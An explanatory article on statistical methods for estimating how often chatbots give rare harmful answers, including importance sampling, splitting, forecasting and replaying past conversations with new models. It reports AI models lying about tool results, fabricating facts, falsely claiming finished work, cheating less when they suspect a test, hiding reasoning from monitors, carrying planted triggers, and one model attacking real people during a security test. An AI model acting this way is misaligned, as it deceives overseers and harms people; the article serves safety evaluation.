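For Llama-3.1-8B, rewording the request about xenophobia raised the estimated risk by a factor of about two million. Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate such differences, because it favours estimates that are too high by chance. But when the researchers directly sampled answers to the riskiest rewordings, harmful answers appeared about as often as estimated.

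A single wording can account for nearly all of a question's risk. If users chose equally among the original xenophobia request and its 25 rewordings, the riskiest wording alone would give Llama-3.1-8B an average failure rate of at least 1.1%. A developer who tested only the original wording, even a million times, would probably see no harmful answer.

Trying many wordings once each therefore gives a better estimate of an average rate than trying one wording many times, just as we learn more from 20 messages from 20 users than from 20 messages from one user. A log of real messages already has this variety. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly is more useful for finding out which prompts are dangerous, or when suitable prompts are scarce.

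### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it to happen. Angell and colleagues apply it to language models in four steps.

1. Make a less safe variant of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often.
2. Have the variant answer the prompt n times, and grade the answers.
3. For each harmful answer, calculate how likely the original model and the variant each were to write exactly that text. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each successive token.
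4. Divide the original's probability by the variant's to get a weight, add up the weights of the harmful answers, and divide the total by n.

Let p(x) be the original's probability of writing answer x and q(x) the variant's. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The estimate is:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

This gives the right result on average because a harmful answer x makes up a share q(x) of the variant's answers and contributes p(x)/q(x) each time it appears. Its average contribution is therefore q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x), which is how often the original would write it.

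Suppose a prompt has only two possible harmful answers, A and B.

| Answer | Original's probability | Variant's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 in 100,000 | 30% | 0.0002 |
| B | 2 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.0001 |

In 100 answers, the variant would write A about 30 times and B about 20 times. The weights add up to 30 × 0.0002 + 20 × 0.0001 = 0.008, and dividing by 100 gives 8 in 100,000, the correct probability. A sample of 100 answers from the original would have less than a 1% chance of including either A or B.

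Suppose there is a third harmful answer, C, which the original writes 40 times in 100,000 but the variant only once in 100,000. The true probability of a harmful answer is then 48 in 100,000. There is a 99.9% chance that C does not appear in 100 answers from the variant, in which case the estimate will be about 8 in 100,000, a sixth of the true value. If C does appear, its weight of 40 raises the estimate above 40%. The method is still right on average, but almost every individual estimate is far too low.

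To reduce this danger, Angell and colleagues keep the variant close to the original. They can blend the two models' probabilities at every token, or have the variant generate only the beginning of an answer and the original generate the rest. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings. The blended variant can generate any answer the original can, but a particular answer may still be too unlikely to appear in a sample of practical size.

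With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues also estimated how often two models flattered users or invented facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling, with the largest reduction for the rarest behaviour. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 answers.

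The comparison left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answer in 10,000 tries. It therefore did not test the method on the rarest events, and nothing confirms the estimate of 1 in 200 billion for Phi-4. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so a company that can reach a chatbot only through an API cannot use it.

### Splitting promising answers

In splitting methods, the original model writes every token, but more of the sampling goes to partial answers that seem likely to become harmful. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts one such method from physics.

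Suppose the model begins 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, the program pauses and sorts them into two groups. Two answers look more likely to become harmful, so their group has a total weight of 0.02, and the other 98 have a total weight of 0.98. The program then draws 50 answers from each group, with repeats where necessary, and divides the group's weight equally among them. Each answer now has a weight of 0.0004 in the first group and 0.0196 in the second. The model continues all 100 answers, and the program can regroup them several more times. If it doesn't, and five answers from the first group end up harmful and none from the second do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

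The estimate is right on average no matter how the program groups the answers, because regrouping never changes a group's total weight. But how well the program groups them determines how much the estimates vary. Liu and colleagues tested this on a tiny model that writes children's stories, using an opening that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. The table shows the results of 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. The standard deviation for plain sampling comes from the formula for a proportion.

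| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| Plain sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 |
| Importance sampling by the method of Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouping by toxicity score alone | 1.86 | 4.79 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random grouping | 2.14 | 7.00 |

The best grouping used the model's internal activity early in the story, before there was much text to judge, and the toxicity score later. Plain sampling would need about twice as many stories to be as precise. Importance sampling was less precise than plain sampling here, so its 10- to 20-fold saving does not carry over to every model and event. With every method, the standard deviation was larger than the probability, so a single run could easily be several times too high or too low.

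Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on requests from StrongREJECT, with 1,024 answers per run. For three kinds of harm, the average of five runs was 14% to 26% away from the reference value with Weighted Ensemble, and 31% to 129% away with importance sampling. But the harmful answers were not very rare, with rates of 0.25% to 3.8%. For the two more common kinds, estimates from plain sampling with 1,024 answers would have varied no more than those from Weighted Ensemble. Weighted Ensemble had a clear advantage only for the rarest kind.

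Splitting is more useful when a team later broadens its definition of harm. For another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which raised the rate of stories counted as toxic from about 4 to about 29 in 100,000, and reused their existing samples. The importance sampling estimates were about 60% too low because the variants had learned to write the most toxic stories and seldom wrote the milder ones. The best Weighted Ensemble estimates were within about 2% because the original model had written all the stories they used.

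### Training a variant and mixing two models

Yang and colleagues train the less safe variant instead of adjusting the original as it generates text. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, needs no examples of the rare event, only a signal that shows, even for harmless answers, whether a change to the model makes the event more likely. A penalty keeps the variant close to the original so that training does not concentrate on a few easy ways to produce the event.

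The researchers tested the method mostly on whether a particular token appeared in the text. Their models can calculate that probability precisely, so they could check their estimates for events as rare as 1 in a billion. They counted a method as accurate if at least 95% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true probability. For 50-token passages written by GPT-2 Small, and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to reach that accuracy, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Plain sampling also used more than 800 times as much computing as the method, even with the method's training included.

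The advantage shrinks for more complicated or more common events. When three tokens had to appear in a given order, the method reduced computing by a factor of at most about 35. For a three-token sequence with a probability of 0.26%, training made the method use about 60 times as much computing as plain sampling. Encouragement of self-harm is much harder to turn into a training signal than the presence of a word, so these savings may not carry over to harmful chatbot replies.

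Logit mixing needs neither training nor access to the model's weights. It combines the next-token scores of the original model and a less safe variant in different proportions, and measures how often each mixture gives a harmful answer. If the rate falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% as the original's share increases in equal steps, continuing the trend for one more step gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original alone. In a test on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling. The test measured how well the method separated prompts that produced a harmful answer within 100,000 tries from those that did not. It did not measure the accuracy of the estimated probabilities, which could be wrong because the rate may not keep falling by the same factor.

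| Method | What it needs | Reported saving over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Model weights and examples of harmful answers | 10 to 20 times fewer answers |
| Weighted Ensemble | The ability to pause and copy partial answers, and internal activity for the best results | About 2 times fewer samples in its best settings on one story opening |
| Iterative Unalignment | Model weights, a training signal and training for each kind of event | Over 800 times less computing for very rare single tokens, but a loss for common events |
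| Logit mixing | A less safe variant and both models' token scores | Up to 30 times fewer answers for identifying risky prompts |

### What a finding supports, and what a zero supports

If the original model answers a prompt n times without a harmful event, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on its rate of harmful events for that prompt. If a less safe variant writes the answers and none is harmful, this bound does not apply to the original model, because the original may fail in a way that the variant rarely does, like answer C in the example. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights they observe "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

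A team that wants an upper bound could have the original model write half of the n answers. If all n are clean, the original's half gives a bound of 6/n. The variant's half does not lower that bound without further assumptions about how the two models fail.

A harmful answer in the sample supports a lower bound on the true probability. Importance sampling estimates are never negative and equal the true probability on average, so an estimate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being 20 or more times too high. The same rule limited the gambler's chance of turning 1 dollar into 20. An estimate of 8 in 100,000 therefore supports a 95% lower bound of 4 in a million, as long as the team chose the variant before drawing the sample and the grader is correct. Weighted Ensemble estimates support a lower bound in the same way.

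In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate a lower bound on the elicitation probability, the chance that a prompt produces a harmful answer, with no chance of statistical error. They treat all possible answers to the prompt as a tree that branches at every token. A search program follows the branches that seem most likely to become harmful. When a partial answer is already harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the program adds the probability of that partial answer to a total. If it finds two separate harmful beginnings with probabilities of 3 in a million and 1 in a million, the elicitation probability is at least 4 in a million. Any harmful answers on branches the program didn't visit would make the true probability higher.

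Nazeri and colleagues tested this on four prompts with a small budget of 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful answers, which gave a lower bound of zero and upper bounds between about 4% and 28%. The tree search usually gave a lower bound above zero, but the highest was only about 1.3 in a million. The true probabilities could therefore lie almost anywhere from a tiny fraction of a per cent to several per cent. The search does not reduce the upper bound, and if it finds nothing, the lower bound is zero.

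The lower bound depends on the grader and the sampling settings. For three of the four prompts, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, even if the model mentioned the word only as a warning. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 increased the lower bound for one prompt by a factor of about 10²⁰. A developer therefore has to estimate the bound with the same settings that the deployed chatbot uses.

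| Method | If it finds harmful answers | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling from the original | An estimate with lower and upper bounds | An upper bound of 3/n for that prompt |
| Tree search | A lower bound with no statistical error | No information about the upper limit |
| Importance sampling | An estimate and a lower bound | No upper bound |
| Weighted Ensemble | An estimate and a lower bound | No simple upper bound, because copied answers are not independent |

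### Scoring the estimates

Which of these methods performs best can depend on how their errors are scored. A common score is the squared relative error. An estimate ten times too high scores 81 and one a hundred times too high scores 9,801, but an estimate that is too low scores at most 1. This favours methods that underestimate the rate, even those that estimate it as zero.

Yang and colleagues instead measure the error of each estimate as the number of powers of ten between it and the true rate, and report the 95th percentile of these errors. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so a method that estimates zero in more than 5% of its runs gets the worst possible score.

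Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets users decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, the score is:

score = ∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small number ε keeps the score finite when the estimate is zero, and α controls how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible and α is 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. If α is 2, the penalty for the low estimate is almost five times as large.

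Parulekar and Liu used this score on very small language models. They estimated the probability that a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, with true values between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Methods that used importance sampling to search for such inputs often wrongly returned zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized more, an older method called Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because its estimates tend to be too high.

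A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot has good reason to penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, since underestimates can make a dangerous system look safe. If people will use the estimates to choose which prompts to investigate first, too many overestimates would waste their time, so a balanced score may be more suitable.

### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

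The methods so far estimate the risk of prompts that the developer already has. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of the worst prompt among many more that nobody has tested. They first estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then:

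ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that only 1 in n prompts exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Converting the score back gives the forecast elicitation probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, ln p(n) shrinks toward zero by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the fitted line gives a probability of 10⁻⁸ for the riskiest 1 in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest 1 in 1,000. The exponent goes from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase.

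| Prompts | Forecast elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specified harmful answer, which leaves out other ways of giving the same information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

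Across all the test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once. That chance can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. With 100,000 prompts that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 63%. Forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were off by 1.3 powers of ten on average.

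In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

In the running example, suppose a service answers one billion messages a day and 0.05% of them, or 500,000, show signs of suicidal thoughts. A developer could estimate the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 of these crisis messages and forecast the highest probability among all 500,000. That is 500 times as many messages, which is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested. Forecasting from 1,000 ordinary messages to the full billion would cover a million times as many, far beyond any of their tests. Either forecast would depend heavily on which messages happened to be the ten riskiest in its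 sample.

Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with their 7,725 reworded requests. They estimated the risks of a random 30% and used those estimates to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, with good results. But rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides of the split, which makes the task easier than predicting the risk of new questions.

Both forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the source changes, and they note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their prompts to it.

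## Applying the bound to a new model or a later month

The bound of 10.9 in a million applies to the logged chatbot and the people who used it at the time. An operator usually wants to know about next month, or about the model that will replace this one. To keep using the bound, the operator has to assume that the model, its users, its tools and its surroundings stay the same. The surroundings include the operator's instructions to the model, safety filters, and events that change what people ask about.

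Doctors make a similar assumption when they apply trial results to patients who are older or sicker than those in the trial. Suppose a drug causes a reaction in 1 in 10,000 people with healthy kidneys and 1 in 1,000 people with kidney disease, and the trial admitted only people with healthy kidneys. If a fifth of the patients who later take the drug have kidney disease, the overall rate is 2.8 in 10,000. That is nearly three times the trial's rate, although the drug and each patient's risk are unchanged.

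A chatbot's rate can change in the same way. In the running example, about 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, and a failure rate of 1 in 500 on those messages would mean one failure per million messages overall. If the operator promotes the chatbot to teenagers and the share of crisis messages rises to 0.2%, the overall rate rises to four per million. The failure rate per crisis message is still 1 in 500, so a bound per opportunity is more reliable than a bound per message when the mix of users changes. It may still be wrong if the new users express distress in ways the old ones didn't.

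Replacing the model is a larger change, because any answer might be different. The operator could grade a new log of the new model's answers, but by then users will have received them.

### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation estimates a new model's rate of harmful outputs before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it among the company's current methods. Williams and colleagues carried it out in five steps.

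1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Grade the replies for each known kind. The share that meets the definition is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real traffic with the same instructions and compare.

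The sample contained about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each from the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. It excluded some traffic, including the business products and the API. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, 11 were disallowed content, such as hate and help with self-harm, and nine were misalignment, such as lying about a tool's results.

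In the running example, the operator would send each of the million messages to the new model, with the conversation before it. If the same grader again finds nothing, the bound on the new model's rate in the replay is also 10.9 in a million. Its rate in real use could still be higher if the replay differs from real use.

One difference from real use is that the old model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation. If the new model had written them, the user might have reacted differently. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that simulated several turns. But for replies that encourage emotional reliance on the chatbot, they forecast a rate of 10.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later measured 32.1. A new model that draws users in gradually would produce an underestimate like this, although there are other possible explanations.

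### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first was one of OpenAI's standard tests, which uses hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers only nine kinds of disallowed content. The second was to assume that each rate would match the previous model's.

| Comparison | Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, for changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | Hard prompts: 7 of 13 |
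| Correct direction, for all changes | 20 of 27 | Hard prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate | 6 of 9 | Hard prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate | 11 of 20 | Unchanged rates: 9 of 20 |

Three of the six cases in which the hard prompts gave the wrong direction of change concerned extremism. None of the four models, including GPT-5.4, gave an unsafe answer to any extremism prompt, so the test showed no difference between them. In real traffic, however, the rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold, from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

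The simulation had a slightly worse average score than the guess that rates would stay the same, though it was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. An operator can't use this pattern to decide which method to trust, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

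The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The simulation predicted the threefold increase in lying about tools almost exactly. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the disguised use of the browser tool for arithmetic. It predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the rate tripled, and the forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have given an estimate about three times too low.

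OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across all the releases and describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation afterwards and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the actual rates. The team therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before the release.

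After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues also found two errors in the figures for the simpler methods. The registration listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made assuming unchanged rates look less accurate than it was. The other error weakened the estimates from the hard prompts. After correcting it, the simulation beat those estimates in 6 of 9 categories instead of 8, and the team no longer describes that comparison as confirmatory.

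### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real service or because users have started to write different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment. Because the model and the messages are the real ones, any difference from the actual rate comes from the replay environment or chance. They then compared these answers with GPT-5.4's answers to messages from GPT-5.2's deployment, so that only the messages differed.

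Most of the largest errors came from the replay environment. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the environment errors was generating replies with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this. That is encouraging, but the 2.5 was calculated for one release, and the two sets of messages were only a few months apart. A longer gap or a major new feature could change the messages much more.

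Rates also change while the same model is in service. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, weekly rates for the earlier models varied more within one deployment than between successive models. For the categories with the largest changes, rates varied more between models. OpenAI updated the models' instructions and made other adjustments during these deployments, so changes in what users wrote may explain only part of the variation. Whatever the cause, an operator who keeps the same model cannot assume that next month's rate will be the same.

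A clean log also bounds only the average rate over the period it covers. If the million messages in the running example arrived evenly over four weeks, each week had 250,000, and the bound for any one week, chosen in advance, is about 44 in a million instead of 10.9. The rate in one week could therefore be about four times the monthly bound without contradicting the log.

### How much margin to allow

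The simplest way to allow for change is to multiply the bound by a factor k. If the operator assumes the real rate will be at most k times the rate in the replay, the bound in the running example becomes 10.9 × k in a million. The log provides no evidence about k, but the record of earlier forecasts provides some. The table shows how often each factor would have been too small for GPT-5.4.

| Factor | Upper bound per million messages | Categories where the actual rate exceeded the forecast by more than this factor |
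|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 12 of 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 5 of 20 |
| 4 | 44 | 1 of 20 |
| 21 | 230 | 0 of 20 |

A factor of 2 would have been too small in a quarter of the categories, even though the median error was 1.5. A factor of 4 would have covered every category except calculator hacking.

Taking the higher of the forecast and the previous model's rate would have worked better than using either alone. The actual rate would have been more than twice the estimate in only three categories, and never more than 3.5 times the estimate. The rule looks good partly because we are choosing it with hindsight, but it is easy to follow. For a harm with no known events, it requires both a clean log from the old model and a clean replay with the new one.

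An operator who skips the replay has to rely on how much rates usually change between models. Williams and colleagues report 27 such changes for disallowed content over three releases, and the rate more than doubled in six of them. The rate of unsafe help with self-harm was among the most stable and never changed by more than a factor of 1.4 from one model to the next, so a factor of 2 looks reasonable for the running example.

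However, a harm that has never appeared in a log may behave more like extremism, the rarest kind of content in the study. Its rate rose about 18-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, to 2 per 100,000. That is about four cases in a sample of 200,000, so some of the rise may be due to chance, but chance affects every estimate of a very rare harm. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, or 5 in a million, and the bound in the running example is only about twice that rate.

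### Public conversations as a substitute

People outside a company can't replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method on WildChat, a set of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access. They had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, where guessing would give 50%.

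In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Old conversations can also reveal a new model's behavior. WildChat showed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 was known for it.

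Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour as for the other categories. These six, which include falsely claiming to have finished work, mostly arise when a model uses tools or works on long tasks. A few extreme misses probably account for much of the difference, since forecasts for all kinds of misalignment were off by a factor of only 3.6 on average. Most WildChat conversations are also very short. About two-thirds of those in the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

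Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact, presumably because the doubt often appears only in the reasoning.

Suppose an outside auditor replays 100,000 WildChat conversations with a new chatbot, and a grader with 80% recall finds no harmful replies. The bound for the replay is 37.5 in a million. Allowing for a factor of 11 raises it to about 410 in a million, still low enough to rule out a badly unsafe chatbot.

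Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies by asking GPT-5.4 to find any misaligned behaviour in replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes test conversations, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure common faults, such as invented facts. If so, the agreement adds little to what we know about rare and serious harms. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured other OpenAI models, although a second OpenAI judge produced almost the same ranking.

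### New tools, new attacks and hidden triggers

If a chatbot gains the ability to send emails next month, last month's log contains no requests to send one. The operator can offer the tool to the model during a replay, but the old messages come from users who didn't know it would exist. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method works when a model's capabilities expand suddenly.

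Tools also make the replay harder. An agent that edits files and calls other services may take hundreds of actions, each depending on the state of the outside world at that moment. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

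In a test of the simulator's realism, GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose wrong 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. The second figure is about as good as possible, since guessing would give 50%. A more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The sessions also came from only one company's programmers.

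A new attack can also raise the rate overnight. Suppose somebody discovers a wording that makes the chatbot describe a suicide method half the time, and posts it online. If 100,000 of a large service's billion daily messages contain that wording, the chatbot will produce 50,000 harmful replies a day, or 50 in a million. That exceeds the 44 in a million that a factor of 4 allows, even though last month's log was clean and the model hasn't changed. OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as an addition to testing by people who deliberately attack the model. These testers may find the wording first, but they can't tell the operator how many users will copy it.

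A model could also have a fault that only a rare trigger sets off, such as a phrase someone planted in its training data. If the phrase appears in none of a million independent messages, the rule of three limits its share of past traffic to 3 in a million, but someone who knows the phrase can still send it as often as they like. Generating more answers to the same messages will not help, because none of them contains the trigger. Sampling risky conversations more heavily, which Williams and colleagues suggest for other rare failures, will not help either. If the trigger is a future date, a replay that shows the model only past dates will not set off the fault. The operator can easily test later dates, but has little chance of guessing a secret phrase.

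### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues used three measures of how often GPT-5.2 might recognise a test. For one, a separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it came from real use or a test. The other two were based on signs of recognition in GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The last column gives the range for two groups of tests, one for scheming and one for reward hacking, which is scoring well without doing the task properly.

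| Measure | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% |

Suppose a model misbehaved only when it believed it was in real use, and formed that belief as often as the first row suggests. The replay would then give almost exactly the right rate, because the model would suspect a test about as often in the replay as in real use. The alignment tests would show almost no misbehaviour, however common it was in real use.

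Suspicion was slightly less common in the replay than in real use. A commenter on the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues attributes this to unexpected tool failures, which can make a model think the situation is staged.

More recent models seem to think about tests much more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines leading models before their release. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. This figure comes from a test rather than a replay of ordinary conversations, so it should be compared with the last column of the table. It counts every run in which the model considered the question, whatever it concluded.

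It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

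Other experiments give different answers for different models. The forum writer peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of runs for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The author calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. If they hold, the older model's record would be a poor guide to how far we can trust tests of the newer one.

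In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six models did worse in the tests. Agents did substantially better when told the test's correct purpose and substantially worse when told a wrong one, but telling them that they were in a test made no significant difference. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For the agents in this study, a failure rate from tests would probably overstate the rate in real use.

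A model that suspects it is being tested can still do serious harm outside the test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. An operator who finds a harmful reply in a replay should therefore not discard it just because the model seemed to suspect a test.

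Two of the three measures for GPT-5.2 depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, which may become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that warning, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra wrote down no steps when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave topics out in ordinary use. If a model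 can work out that it is in a test without writing so, an operator can learn less from a low count of written suspicions than they could with GPT-5.2.

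## Deciding whether a clean record is enough and stating the claim

The million clean messages in the running example first gave an upper bound of 3 harmful events per million. Corrections for clustering, missed events and a change of model or month raise the bound to about seven times that. The last column of the table lists the source of each number, and the daily figures are for a service that answers one billion messages a day.

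| Step | Upper bound per million messages | Possible events per day | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 clean messages, treated as independent | 3 | 3,000 | A count |
| Correlation of 0.1 between messages from the same user | 8.7 | 8,700 | An assumption |
| Grader recall of 80% | 10.9 | 10,900 | A test on 100 known cases |
| Factor of 2 for a new model or a later month | 22 | 22,000 | An assumption, guided by OpenAI's forecasts |

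Only the count and the recall were measured, and the accuracy of the recall depends on the quality of the known cases. The correlation is a guess. The factor of 2 may be optimistic, because Williams and colleagues report that their forecasts generally fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates. A factor of 5 would raise the bound to 54 in a million. The bound in the last row therefore has 95% confidence only if the assumptions are right.

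A team that made the cautious choice at every step would assume full correlation, allow for the uncertainty in recall and use a factor of 4 for the change of model. Its upper bound would be about 420 in a million, or 420,000 events a day. That is probably far too pessimistic, but nothing in the log rules it out.

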